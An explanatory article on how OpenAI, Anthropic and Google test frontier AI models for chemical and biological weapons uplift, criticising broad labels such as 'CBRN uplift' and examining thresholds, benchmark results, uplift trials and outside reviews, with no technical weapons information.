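# Criticism of broad risk labels such as "CBRN uplift" in tests of dangerous AI capabilities

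## What a broad risk label leaves out

Companies that build the most capable AI models test them before release for abilities that could help someone cause mass harm. Some of these tests cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, which policy documents often treat as a single category, CBRN. Developers publish the results in a system card, a report that accompanies a new model and describes its safety tests, and often summarize them in a phrase such as "CBRN uplift". Uplift is how much better people do at a task with the AI model than with the tools they would otherwise have.

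A risk label such as "CBRN uplift" is a broad category under which a developer reports danger without stating in full who would do the harm and how. Critics object that a test score tied only to such a label cannot show what difference the model would make to an actual attacker. They ask developers to start from a threat model, a stated account of who might cause harm, with what weapon and resources, by what steps, and where AI would help. The dispute matters because developers rely partly on these tests to decide which safeguards a model needs.

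### From threat model to safeguard

The tests are part of what METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, calls a frontier safety policy, a protocol a company uses to try to keep the risks from its models at an acceptable level. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* traces the idea to 2023 and counts twelve developers that have published such a policy. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, issued its first such policy in September 2023. Its February 2026 post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, describes the founding principle as an "if-then" commitment. If a model exceeds a certain level of capability, called the capability threshold, the company must introduce stricter safeguards.

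OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out the steps in between. OpenAI keeps a threat model for each category of danger it tracks, and an internal committee, the Safety Advisory Group, approves it. The company derives a capability threshold from the threat model, then builds or borrows tests that should indicate when an AI model has reached that threshold. Nobody can safely run the real task, so developers use a safe substitute, called a proxy test. OpenAI's biological tests cover five stages of creating a biological threat, from the first idea to release, and include questions on troubleshooting laboratory processes.

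Testers then try to get the model to do everything an attacker could get it to do. OpenAI uses the highest settings, its best supporting software and a version of the model that almost never refuses, and it still regards the result as a lower bound. For each automated test, it decides in advance on an "indicative threshold", a score at which the model may have reached the capability threshold. The Safety Advisory Group weighs the score with the other evidence. It may conclude that the model has or has not crossed the capability threshold, or ask for a deeper study, such as a trial in a working laboratory. A model that crosses the High threshold needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that crosses the upper threshold, Critical, also needs them during development.

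Developers sometimes reason that if a model fails a task clearly easier than the real one, it is not dangerous. This is called a rule-out. When tests cannot show that a model is below a threshold, a developer may treat it as above the threshold, which is called a precautionary designation.

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) follows much the same order, with an "alert threshold" set slightly ahead of the capability threshold so that the company has time to respond. Anthropic has loosened the link between test and threshold. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) says the company cannot yet specify in great detail in advance which evaluations will decide whether a model has passed a threshold. It asks developers for a strong argument that their systems are safe. The description of the danger that the argument must address matters more under this approach, because the decision depends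 less on a preset score.

### What a threat model has to fix

A test score measures performance on the test. To read it as a statement about weapons, one needs to know at least the following:

- the actor, meaning how skilled the person or group is and what money, staff and equipment they have;
- the weapon, or at least the class of weapon, and whether it is a known one or a new one;
- the step at which the model helps, and whether that step is the one holding the actor back;
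- the baseline, which is how well the actor would do without the model, for example with internet search only;
- the size of the harm that would follow if the attack worked.

An invented example shows how much depends on these items. Suppose a developer tests its model on laboratory troubleshooting and the model answers 60% of the questions correctly. All the figures in the next three paragraphs are also made up.

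The score is reassuring when the actor is a novice with no laboratory, materials or tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that is hard to put into words and that people usually learn by doing. Troubleshooting advice supplies none of these. The novice also cannot tell right answers from wrong ones. If the project ran into ten such problems in a row, and the novice followed the model's advice on each without being able to check it, the chance of getting through all ten would be 0.6 to the power of ten, or about 0.6%.

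By contrast, a trained biologist with a working laboratory who has managed every other step needs the model to solve only one problem. The model has a 60% chance of solving it at the first attempt, and the biologist can test the advice and ask again if it fails. If every new answer had the same independent chance of being right, the chance of getting at least one right answer in three would be 1 − 0.4³, or about 94%. The true figure would probably be lower, because models tend to repeat their mistakes. For this actor, the same 60% is a reason to hold the model back until safeguards are ready.

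Adding a baseline helps but is not enough. Suppose the novice scores 10% on the test with internet search alone, the biologist scores 55%, and both score 60% with the model. Measured uplift is then 50 percentage points for the novice and 5 for the biologist, even though the biologist is the greater concern. The average over the whole test hides the model's help with the one question on which the biologist was stuck, and the novice's large gain comes on a step that was never the main obstacle. A developer could correctly report either figure as "CBRN uplift", and readers would still not know which actor to worry about.

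### How three developers word their thresholds

Developers publish more than a label, but their thresholds differ considerably in how much of a threat model they contain. The table below breaks four of these thresholds into parts. OpenAI's is the High threshold for biological and chemical capability. Anthropic has two, one for known weapons and one for novel weapons, which it calls CB-1 and CB-2 in its reports on individual models. Both cover only chemical and biological weapons, whereas its earlier policy used the term CBRN. Google's threshold is named "CBRN uplift level 1".

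None of these texts is likely to last long. OpenAI's framework is from April 2025. In August 2026 the company said it was rewriting the framework, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* shows that the company was still applying the existing version in September. Anthropic's wording comes from version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July 2026 and was the fifth version in under five months. Google's comes from version 3.1, of April 2026.

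| | OpenAI: High | Anthropic: known weapons | Anthropic: novel weapons | Google: CBRN uplift level 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Help from the model | Partly fixed: "meaningful counterfactual assistance" | Partly fixed: "significantly help" | Fixed: "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" | Open: "uplift", of no stated amount |
| Actor's skill | Fixed: "anyone with a basic relevant technical background" | Fixed: "basic technical backgrounds (e.g., undergraduate STEM degrees)" | Fixed: recent PhDs from "top-tier international programs" | Open |
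| Actor's resources | Open | Open: "individuals or groups" | Fixed: "millions of dollars available" | Partly fixed: "low to medium resourced actors" |
| Weapon | Partly fixed: "known biological or chemical threats" | Partly fixed: non-novel "chemical and/or biological weapons" | Partly fixed: novel chemical and biological weapons | Open: any CBRN threat in the "reference scenarios" |
| Step | Partly fixed: "create" | Partly fixed: "create/obtain and deploy" | Fixed: "end-to-end agent design and deployment" | Open |
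| Baseline | Fixed: "tools available in 2021" | Open | Fixed: "the best AI models as of 2023" | Partly fixed: "a baseline without generative AI" |
| Size of harm | Fixed elsewhere in the framework: thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | Partly fixed: "serious potential for catastrophic damages" | Fixed: "comparable to or worse than those of COVID-19" | Open: "severe scale" |

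Google's wording is the least specific, because its framework defines neither "reference scenarios" nor "severe scale". In April 2026 Google added a lower level for attacks that could cause "significant but not severe harm", so a second boundary now depends on the undefined word "severe". Google says it has developed specific scenarios for each of its risk domains, so the missing detail may well exist inside the company, but outside readers cannot apply the threshold to a published score. Both readings of the invented 60% would be compatible with the threshold, since a novice without a laboratory and a biologist with a modest one could each count as a low to medium resourced actor.

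OpenAI's threshold is more specific about the actor's skill, the baseline and the harm. It counts all the help that an AI model gives beyond the tools available in 2021, including help that other companies' models already offer, so a model could cross the threshold while adding nothing to what an attacker can get elsewhere. OpenAI considers the risk from rival models separately, when it decides whether its safeguards are sufficient. The threshold does not specify whether the novice has a laboratory. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* also objects that it is unclear whether the model must enable 0.01% of novices or all of them. Those readings differ by a factor of ten thousand, and a developer could defend very different pass marks under each.

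A model reaches OpenAI's Critical threshold if it enables "an expert" to develop a highly dangerous novel threat, or if, connected to tools and equipment, it can carry out the whole engineering or synthesis cycle without human intervention. A test written for novices would be the wrong evidence for either, because the actor is an expert in the first case and the model itself in the second. OpenAI also still uses the broad label alongside these narrower descriptions. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, written in May 2026 to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union, lists CBRN as a single risk category.

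Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons comes closest to a full threat model. It specifies the obstacle, which is the scarcity of world-leading specialists (Anthropic suggests a figure in the hundreds), and describes a team that real attackers could plausibly assemble and that could do without such a specialist if it had the model. Anthropic reworded this threshold in May 2026 "to better track the threat model of concern" (Anthropic 2026, list of versions). Most of the precise detail is in four footnotes, and none of it is technical information about weapons. The threshold for known weapons has no such notes on baseline or resources, although it covers less skilled actors, for whom laboratory access matters most.

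### A sound threat model and a sound test

A precise threshold is only half of what a claim about risk requires. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, December 2024) argues more generally that knowing whether an AI model increases biological risk requires both a sound threat model and a robust method of testing it. The review, whose thirteen authors came from the AI company Cohere, Stanford, MIT and other institutions, found the research of the time weak on both counts.

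In an early experiment, Soice and colleagues (2023) asked three groups of three or four students without scientific training to plan a biological attack using chatbots. They concluded that such models would make the means of causing a pandemic widely accessible, but the study had no comparison group, so it couldn't show whether the students would have got as far with a search engine. In 2024, researchers at the RAND Corporation added that comparison. They randomly assigned 45 participants to plan an attack with either the internet alone or the internet and a language model, and found no statistically significant difference in the plans' scores. OpenAI ran a larger study of GPT-4 with 100 people, half of them biologists with doctorates and half undergraduates, and also found no significant uplift.

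Anthropic reported "minor uplift" for its Claude 3 model, but did not give the number of participants or make clear whether the effect was statistically significant. Peppin and colleagues nonetheless write above their summary of these studies that every comparison with internet access found a non-significant increase, which slightly overstates what the Claude 3 result shows. A trial with 45 people can easily miss a moderate effect, so a null result from a sample of this size does not rule one out. The review mentions small samples as a weakness of the research.

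Peppin and colleagues' criticism of the threat models is more fundamental, because better experiments of the same kind would not answer it. All four studies looked at information and planning, but an attack also requires someone to obtain materials, produce the agent and disperse it, which takes equipment, specialist training and practical skill. Peppin and colleagues knew of no empirical study that connected better access to information with success at those later stages. They therefore recommend "whole-chain risk analysis", in which researchers examine how a model affects each stage of an attack and the transitions between stages, rather than testing biological knowledge alone. Their criticism applies to the novice in the invented example, who makes better plans but may be no more likely to carry out an attack successfully.

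The review also concluded that the language models then available posed no immediate risk. That finding is now historical, because the newest model in the four studies was Claude 3 and the evidence doesn't cover later models. OpenAI has since written in *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* that it expects upcoming models to reach its High level in biology. In September 2026, Anthropic said that it had blocked scientists who used Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development, according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI*. This is evidence of concern about real users, including trained ones, but it doesn't measure how much Claude helped them. The review presented precise threat models as a change that researchers would need to make as AI capabilities increased, so its demand for them did not depend on the weakness of the models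 of 2024.

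## Three multiple-choice tests of OpenAI's o1-preview

In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, an early version of a model trained to reason through a problem before answering. In the system card, OpenAI (2024) rated the model's CBRN risk "medium", one level above GPT-4o's. It found that o1-preview could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat. It said the model did not enable non-experts to create one, because that takes "hands-on laboratory skills that the models cannot replace".

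Luca Righetti replied that autumn on the blog Planned Obsolescence. He argued that OpenAI's published tests could not show whether o1-preview met the company's own definition of "high" risk, and he doubted that OpenAI knew either. He did not claim that the model was dangerous, and he credited OpenAI with publishing enough detail for outsiders to check its reasoning. Righetti wrote in a personal capacity, but his employer, the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, had funded two of the three tests he discussed.

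### Why the difference between "medium" and "high" mattered

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), the policy in force at the time, had four levels of risk: low, medium, high and critical. A model reached medium if it gave existing experts "meaningfully improved assistance" in creating a known CBRN threat. It reached high if it gave such assistance to anyone with basic training in a relevant field, such as an introductory undergraduate biology course, or if it enabled an expert to develop a novel threat.

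If OpenAI rated a model high, or forecast that it would reach high, the company could not release it until safeguards had reduced the remaining risk to medium. OpenAI also had to tighten security to prevent anyone from stealing the model and running it without those safeguards. According to Righetti, OpenAI had not committed to any special precautions for a model rated medium. OpenAI gave o1-preview the same rating with and without its safety training, so the case for immediate release depended on the claim that the model could not help a novice.

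The 2023 policy also contained a mock scorecard with examples of evidence that OpenAI might use. In one example, people write instructions for developing a biological agent, either with a search engine alone or with a search engine and the model. OpenAI proposed this comparison for specialists with doctorates and for undergraduates, and suggested equivalents for chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons. The scorecard was illustrative and didn't bind the company, but it shows that OpenAI had already considered measuring uplift for a stated actor against a stated baseline. In the o1-preview card, however, OpenAI's evidence about novices came from tests in which no novice took part.

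### When a failed test is reassuring

OpenAI based the claim about laboratory skills on three multiple-choice tests, which it used as proxies. Righetti argued that such tests would support the claim only if they were clearly easier than helping a novice in a laboratory and o1-preview clearly failed them.

Any rule-out depends on a test that is easier than the real task. A model that can do the real task should also pass the easier test, so a model that fails the test cannot do the real task. If the test is harder than the real task or measures something else, a model could fail it and still help a novice. A pass leaves the developer without evidence of safety, but it does not show that the model is dangerous, since the model may still be unable to do the real task.

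Judging that a model has failed also requires a pass mark. OpenAI did not give one for any of the three tests in the o1-preview card, so Righetti compared the model with human experts where he could. Expert performance is a reasonable substitute, although an attacker might need less or more help than an expert could give.

### The results

The table combines the scores in OpenAI's card with the expert scores and judgements in Righetti's post. Righetti attributes the scores of 74.5%, 69.1% and 39.4% to a near-final version of o1-preview. The order of the bars in OpenAI's charts indicates that these scores belong to a version without safety training, and that the near-final version scored slightly lower. The difference does not affect his argument.

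| | ProtocolQA | Gryphon tacit knowledge test | Cloning Scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | 108 | Not stated | 33 |
| GPT-4o | 57.4% | 66.7% | 39.4% |
| o1-preview without safety training | 74.5% | 69.1% | 39.4% |
| o1-preview, near-final version | 73.1% | 66.7% | 36.4% |
| o1-preview, final version | 81% | Not stated | Not stated |
| Human experts | About 79% | Not stated | About 60% |
| Clearly easier than helping a novice? | Probably | Hard to judge | No |
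| Did o1-preview clearly fail? | No | Unknown | It scored below experts, who had better tools |

In ProtocolQA, a test from the research organisation FutureHouse, the model has to work out what went wrong in a laboratory procedure after the test's makers have added errors or removed details. Righetti considered this one of the easier laboratory skills, especially with answer options to choose from, so a clear failure would have been solid evidence. But the final version of o1-preview scored about as well as FutureHouse's experts, who could search the web. With 108 questions, sampling error is roughly seven percentage points either way, so the scores of 81% and 79% are effectively equal. OpenAI did not mention the expert score in its card.

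Gryphon Scientific, which has experience with dangerous biological agents, helped OpenAI write the tacit knowledge test. Only people who work in the field or have tried the procedures are supposed to know the answers. Righetti thought the test was harder than ProtocolQA and more relevant to weapons, but he couldn't say how hard it was because neither company had published sample questions. OpenAI wrote that o1-preview without safety training "non-trivially" outperformed GPT-4o. The gain was 2.4 percentage points, and the near-final version with safety training did no better than GPT-4o.

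The more serious problem was the missing expert score. A result of 69% suggests partial failure only if 100% is achievable, and difficult multiple-choice tests often contain questions with wrong or disputed answers. Righetti cited GPQA, a science test in which only 74% of questions had uncontroversially correct answers, and the virology section of MMLU, in which only 43% of questions were free of errors. If the Gryphon test had similar flaws, o1-preview might already have matched the experts.

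In Cloning Scenarios, also by FutureHouse, the model has to predict the outcome of experiments in which scientists copy and combine pieces of DNA. Human experts answer about 60% of the questions correctly, using specialized software and taking between 10 minutes and an hour on each. Guessing would give 20%, and o1-preview scored about halfway between the two. This was the only one of the three tests with a visible gap between o1-preview and the experts. Righetti noticed that four of the five scores in OpenAI's chart were exactly 39.4% and suspected a measurement problem, believing the test had 41 questions. OpenAI reports using 33. With 33 questions, a score of 39.4% is 13 correct answers and identical scores are less surprising, but sampling error rises to about 17 points either way. The true gap between o1-preview and the experts could be quite small.

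Cloning Scenarios is also the weakest of the three as a measure of whether a model can help a novice. FutureHouse designed it to test whether models could assist professional biologists with new research. A model could do badly on it and still be useful to an attacker because, as Righetti pointed out, cloning work for some viruses may be easier than these questions, and some CBRN threats involve no cloning.

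Another result in the card makes the claim about novices harder to accept. OpenAI asked 44 biologists to compare answers from a version of o1-preview without safety training with strong answers written by other experts. In 74% of comparisons, the biologists judged the model's answer easier to carry out successfully in a laboratory. Easier instructions would presumably be of some use to a novice too, but the biologists compared only written answers, so the result doesn't show that a novice could follow either set.

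### Which faults come from the label

Many of Righetti's objections concern measurement, and OpenAI could have addressed them without changing the CBRN label. One is the missing expert score, and another is elicitation, the effort testers make to get a model's best performance. OpenAI asked o1-preview each multiple-choice question 32 times and scored its most common answer, but the model did not have the DNA software that experts use for the cloning questions. It also had to solve each problem in a single step, whereas an expert divides it into parts.

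Evidence is mixed on whether better elicitation would have changed the result. Righetti reports that the US government's AI Safety Institute soon afterwards gave o1-preview and other models access to DNA software and found "no clear effect" on the cloning test. In computer security, however, a Google team raised a model's benchmark score from about 5–25% to 75–100% several months after the model's release. Righetti therefore suggested that developers forecast such improvements. Anthropic had done this for Claude 3, estimating a 30% chance that the model would trigger at least one of the company's CBRN tests within three months.

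Testing the model alone may also understate what a person can do with it. On an earlier set of long biology questions, OpenAI reported that novices scored 20–30% with the internet and 50–70% with GPT-4o. It later reported that GPT-4o alone scored around zero. Righetti cautions that OpenAI might have changed the questions or the scoring between the two reports. If the figures are comparable, the score of a model tested alone is a poor measure of uplift.

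Other faults come from the label. The definition of "high" described the novice's training but referred only to "a CBRN threat", without specifying which weapon. This makes an average score hard to interpret. Righetti asked what it would mean if a model scored about 90% on questions about one pathogen and about 40% on another. With equal numbers of questions, the average would be 65%, close to o1-preview's score on the Gryphon test. An attacker needs only one weapon, so the 90% would be the relevant figure. OpenAI did not publish results by pathogen, so outside readers cannot tell whether o1-preview's scores differed in this way.

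The cloning test's relevance also depends on the weapon. A clear failure is reassuring if cloning is the main obstacle to making the weapon, but the score is irrelevant for a weapon that requires no cloning, even with better baselines or elicitation.

OpenAI also rated CBRN risk as a whole but published test results only for biology. It ran some chemistry tests as background but left their scores out of the card. It focused on biology because this is the area of catastrophic risk with the lowest barriers to entry. That is a sensible way to set priorities, but it leaves readers with no measurement of the other three kinds of weapon. None of the biology tests in the card covered novel threats, although a model that enabled an expert to develop one would also have been rated "high".

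### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI published the *o1 System Card* (2024) in December with the full version of the model. Several of its new tests address Righetti's objections about measurement, though OpenAI does not present them as a reply to him and may have already planned them. The card adds expert scores for the Gryphon test, 57% for the median expert and 80% for the experts' consensus. Every model scored above the median expert and below the consensus, so Righetti's suspicion about the 69% was at least partly right.

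The choice between those two baselines depends on the threat model. A lone novice would gain a great deal from an adviser who knows more than the median expert, while a team that already includes several specialists would gain much less. OpenAI reported both figures without saying which one should be used to judge whether a model can help a novice.

OpenAI also removed the answer options from ProtocolQA and gave the new version to 19 scientists with doctorates and more than a year of laboratory experience. The scientists' median score was 42% and their consensus score was 57%, and all the models scored below both. This was the fullest answer to Righetti, because OpenAI now had a troubleshooting test with an expert baseline that its models did not reach. Removing the options makes the test harder, but it is probably still easier than helping a novice, since each question clearly describes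 the procedure and the result, and a real novice may not know what to report.

On BioLP-Bench, a similar published test, o1-preview scored 36% against an expert average of 38.4%, which is not a clear failure. The list of tests no longer included Cloning Scenarios. OpenAI also filled the gap on novel threats by asking outside specialists to try 34 scenarios with the full o1 model. They rated 22 medium, 12 low and none high.

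The overall rating stayed at medium, and OpenAI repeated its statement about hands-on skills. It added that its results "should still be seen as a lower bound for potential risks". OpenAI thereby acknowledged the concern about elicitation but weakened the rule-out, which requires an upper limit on what a model can do.

In April 2025, OpenAI rewrote the Preparedness Framework and narrowed the label from four kinds of weapon to two, chemical and biological. It moved nuclear and radiological weapons to a separate group of "research categories", which need further work before they qualify for regular tracking. It also dropped the low and medium levels, keeping only High and Critical. The tests still concentrated on biological weapons, and OpenAI used the biological tests as indicators for both kinds.

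The new High threshold is closer to a threat model than the old one because it specifies a novice and a 2021 baseline. It is also narrower. Under the 2023 policy, a model that enabled an expert to develop a novel threat was rated High, but the new policy rates such a model Critical, and only if the threat is "highly dangerous". The High threshold still covers "known biological or chemical threats" in general, so Righetti's point about averages over different pathogens still applies. In the same document, OpenAI wrote that its evaluations had so far shown that even its most advanced models, without safeguards, could not yet pose severe risks in areas such as biology. Righetti had disputed essentially the same inference.

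### The laboratory study at Los Alamos

Righetti had welcomed one project that could have provided more direct evidence. In July 2024, two months before it released o1-preview, OpenAI (2024) announced a study with Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US government research centre. Experts and novices would attempt harmless laboratory tasks with help from GPT-4o. OpenAI explained that written answers do not fully capture the skills involved, because describing a measurement is much easier than carrying it out on real samples. This supports the idea that written tests are easier than the real task, but that helps rule out a dangerous capability only if the model fails the tests. OpenAI released o1-preview before it had results from the study.

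In December 2025, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues published *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, a study of ten Los Alamos employees with no experience of laboratory biology. The researchers randomly divided them into two groups of five, one with the internet only and the other with the internet and ChatGPT o1. Each participant had three days to make common laboratory bacteria produce a particular protein, and could try again after a failure.

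Three of the five people with ChatGPT completed every step at the first attempt, compared with one of the five without it. After the second attempt, the totals were four and three. The researchers found the protein in samples from three people in the ChatGPT group and two in the other. These numbers are too small to establish an effect. If ChatGPT made no difference, a first-attempt gap at least this large in its favour would still occur by chance about one time in four. Staff also helped participants who were stuck, and the task was easy enough for several people to finish without AI.

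Romero-Severson and colleagues therefore call their work a pilot and say only that the results are consistent with uplift. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *The science behind human-AI interactions in biological research* (2025), a summary for a general audience, goes further and says the findings show ways AI can raise novices' skills.

The study included novices, a real laboratory and an internet baseline, all of which were missing in 2024. It could not settle the dispute over o1-preview, because it tested a later model and appeared 15 months after o1-preview's release. By then, as a precaution, OpenAI was already treating newer models as High in biology. Romero-Severson and colleagues doubt that developers could run such a study for every new model. They propose a few large laboratory studies to find out where AI helps people, which researchers could then use to build cheaper tests.

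They also found uplift hard to define without an explicit threat model. For a lone attacker with little skill, the right measure might be whether a participant can finish the procedure with limited supplies. For an attacker who needs a certain quantity of a toxin, it might be the yield of a harmless substitute. The number of participants needed also depends on the attacker. As a rule of thumb, the researchers suggest at least 100 people in the AI group for an attacker with only a 1% chance of giving up after a failure.

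The choice of equipment also matters, because a model may give good advice about one machine and useless advice about another. In early trials, the researchers used a version of ChatGPT that worked with video and speech, and it confidently told volunteers to press a red button on a device that had no red button. The researchers recommend using equipment that matches what the actor in the threat model would have.

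## Claude Opus 4 and the risk Anthropic could not rule out

Before releasing Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, Anthropic asked novices to plan the acquisition of a biological weapon, some with the model and some without, and compared their plans. OpenAI lacked this kind of evidence for o1-preview. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2025), the company still could not "clearly rule out" that Opus 4 needed the safeguards it reserves for models over its CBRN threshold. It therefore released the model under those safeguards, AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), as a "precautionary, provisional action". It released Claude Sonnet 4, a less capable model, at the same time under the baseline ASL-2 safeguards.

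Anthropic set the ASL-3 threshold at significant help with any CBRN weapon for people with basic technical backgrounds. Its later threshold for known weapons was worded similarly but was narrower. Anthropic measured the ASL-3 help against what people could do with the tools available in 2023, and focused on biological weapons that could cause a pandemic.

Anthropic's policy applied ASL-3 to any model that had reached the threshold or that Anthropic had not yet shown to be sufficiently far below it. When it announced the decision, Anthropic said it would keep testing Opus 4 and might remove or adjust the protections if the model turned out to be under the threshold. The protections included automated filters that block a narrow class of weapons-related answers, and more than 100 security controls against theft of the model.

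### The planning trial

Anthropic hired outside participants through two contractors, SepalAI and Mercor. Groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to write a comprehensive plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had only basic internet resources. The other participants also had Claude with research tools and with its safeguards removed. Deloitte graded the plans with a detailed rubric covering the key steps.

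The control group averaged 25%, the Opus 4 group 63% and the Sonnet 4 group 42%. Anthropic gives the uplift as 2.53× for Opus 4 and 1.70× for Sonnet 4. Every participant made critical errors, but Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (September 2025) reports that participants with Claude 4 models made substantially fewer than the control group.

Trials of this kind were rare. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) compares seven developers and finds that only Anthropic reported one.

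Anthropic considered the trial alongside other tests. In the virology tasks, the model worked alone on workflow design and laboratory protocols and was scored on the best of five attempts. The knowledge test compared its answers with experts' answers.

| Test | Anthropic's line | Opus 4 | Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning trial | Acceptable risk at 2.8× or less, significant additional risk at 5× or more | 2.53× | 1.70× |
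| Virology task 1 | Rule-out below 50%, over the threshold above 80% | 83% | 55% |
| Virology task 2 | Same as task 1 | 72% | 63.5% |
| Weapons knowledge questions | As good as experts on at least 27 of 33 | 17 of 33 | 17 of 33 |
| Long conversations with Deloitte's biosecurity staff | No fixed line | Substantially increased risk in some parts of the process | Some improvement, too little to increase harm |

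Opus 4 scored above the upper line on one virology task, but did slightly worse than its predecessor, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, on the knowledge questions. Anthropic considered those questions unreliable because people graded the answers by hand. Sonnet 4 scored above the rule-out line on both virology tasks, in a middle range where Anthropic's own rules required further evaluation. Anthropic noted that the model was still below the upper line and decided, based on all the evidence, that it did not need ASL-3.

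### How close 2.53× was to the line

Anthropic calculates uplift by dividing the average score of the group with the model by the average score of the group without it. With a baseline of 25%, an uplift of 2.8× means a score of 70%. The group with Opus 4 scored 63%.

Opus 4's uplift of 2.53× was under the 2.8× limit that Anthropic's threat analysis had set for acceptable risk. Anthropic nevertheless considered the result so close to that limit that it could not rule out ASL-3.

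The uncertainty in the scores supports that judgement. Anthropic gives the Opus 4 score as 63% ± 13%. Over a baseline of exactly 25%, that is an uplift of about 2.0× to 3.0×, so the upper end is above the threshold. Most of the uncertainty comes from the baseline, which is the score of the control group that worked without the model. Anthropic gives it as 25% ± 13%. If the Opus 4 score stays at 63%, a baseline of 38% gives an uplift of about 1.7×, and a baseline of 12% gives about 5.3×.

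Anthropic does not explain in its account of the trial what "±" means. It is probably not the full spread of scores, because in the earlier trial with Claude 3.7 Sonnet one participant scored 91% in a group that averaged 57% ± 20%. Two other readings lead to different conclusions:

- If "±" is the standard deviation, a measure of how much individual scores varied, and each group had nine people, a rough 95% range for the uplift is 1.8× to 3.6× for Opus 4 and 1.2× to 2.5× for Sonnet 4. The trial then supports Anthropic's decision to treat the two models differently.
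- If "±" is already a 95% confidence interval for the average, the ranges are about 1.4× to 4.4× for Opus 4 and 0.9× to 3.0× for Sonnet 4. The trial then fails to rule out either model.

Grading is another source of error. In the February 2025 system card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic reported an uplift of about 2.1×. Three months later, using an updated rubric from Deloitte, it reported 1.53× for the same model. If the rubric explains the whole difference, changing it lowered the result by more than a quarter, while Opus 4 was only about 10% below the threshold.

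It is also unclear what a score of 63% would mean for an attacker, because the rubric gives credit for each part of a plan, while an attack fails if any essential step fails. Every plan contained critical errors, so there may well have been no workable plans in either group. If so, the trial shows that Opus 4 helped people write better plans, but not that it helped anyone write a workable one.

### The threshold that would need a score of 125%

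In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk of developing bioweapons?*, Ho and Berg (2025), of the research organisation Epoch AI, questioned the upper line. The baseline was 25%, so a fivefold uplift would require a score of 125%. They pointed out that this makes sense only if scores can go above 100%, and Anthropic had not stated the range. If 100% is the maximum, the largest possible uplift in this trial was 4×, and no model could have reached the upper line.

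Anthropic associated uplift of 5× or more with significant additional risk and uplift of 2.8× or less with acceptable risk. The trial could not settle the level of risk for a result between those figures. Because uplift in the trial could not reach 5×, only the 2.8× threshold could affect the decision on Opus 4. When Anthropic listed the same results again in 2026, it gave 2.8× as the ASL-3 threshold and left out the 5× figure.

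The Claude 3.7 Sonnet card says that Anthropic's threat analysis derived both numbers for a "real-world" uplift trial, which would also test practical skill, access to materials and persistence. Few unaided novices would succeed in such a trial, leaving plenty of room for a fivefold increase. In a hypothetical trial where 2% succeeded without the model and 10% with it, the uplift would be 5×. Anthropic then applied a similar threshold to written plans, where partial credit gives even the control group a score of 25%.

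Anthropic described this as conservative, because planning an attack on paper is much easier than carrying it out. The reasoning holds if the model helps at least as much on paper as in reality, but partial credit can hide a large effect. If the chance of writing a plan without any critical error rose from 1% to 10%, the uplift would be 10×, but the average rubric scores could still be 25% and 63%, a ratio of about 2.5×. A limit worked out for the ratio of average scores may therefore not suit the ratio of success rates.

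Anthropic also expressed the upper line as "raw uplift ≥ 0.8" without defining the term. Ho and Berg suggested that it might mean the difference between the scores with and without the model, divided by the score with the model. By this definition, an uplift of 5× gives (5 − 1) / 5 = 0.8, and Opus 4's uplift was about 0.6. They found a simple difference between the scores more natural, but with a 25% baseline that difference cannot exceed 0.75.

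The 0.8 may instead be left over from the rule Anthropic set for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Anthropic had decided in advance that an average score of 80% in the group with access to the model would indicate ASL-3 capabilities, and that a score below 50% would suggest several key steps were wrong. If so, the upper threshold was attainable, at 3.2 times the baseline, and Opus 4 was 17 points below it.

### Epoch AI's review of eight developers

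Ho and Berg published their review in June 2025, three weeks after the release of Opus 4. They wanted to know whether developers' tests gave strong evidence that AI models could help amateurs make biological weapons. They looked at eight companies and found no information from four of them (xAI, Mistral, Alibaba and DeepSeek) on whether they had tested for this risk. Anthropic reported the most, with ten evaluations for Opus 4 compared with four for OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini models. It was also the only company to state clear risk thresholds for individual tests.

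Automatically graded question sets made up about 40% of the biological tests at Anthropic, 50% at OpenAI and 80% at Google DeepMind. Models had already scored above the human expert baseline on most of the published sets. Ho and Berg found low scores reassuring but high scores ambiguous, because the questions leave out much of what makes real laboratory work difficult. A real attacker could, for example, look up the correct published versions of the procedures in ProtocolQA.

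They gave more weight to the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of difficult troubleshooting questions on which expert virologists average 22.1% in their own specialities. Anthropic had called this test saturated, meaning it could no longer distinguish between models, because even Claude 3.7 Sonnet had beaten the experts. Ho and Berg disagreed because the highest score at the time was 43.8%, which left room for better models to score higher.

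For most of the remaining tests, they could do little more than trust what the developers reported. They accepted that some details might be dangerous to publish, but they did not accept that this explained every omission, such as the missing range of scores in the Opus 4 trial. They also noted that developers have an incentive to test too little or underreport what they find, because a worrying result leads to extra safeguards and delay.

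Ho and Berg then considered two objections that the tests did not fully answer. The first is that a written test cannot measure the tacit knowledge that people acquire by working with their hands. The second is that making a virus takes a well-equipped laboratory, which is expensive to run and hard to set up unnoticed. They had doubts about both, because virologists did not seem to regard manual skill as a much greater barrier than the others, and many people already have access to a laboratory.

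They concluded that the existing tests did not provide strong evidence that language models could enable amateurs to develop biological weapons. They still considered Anthropic "largely justified" in activating ASL-3, because the tests made the risk plausible and could not rule it out.

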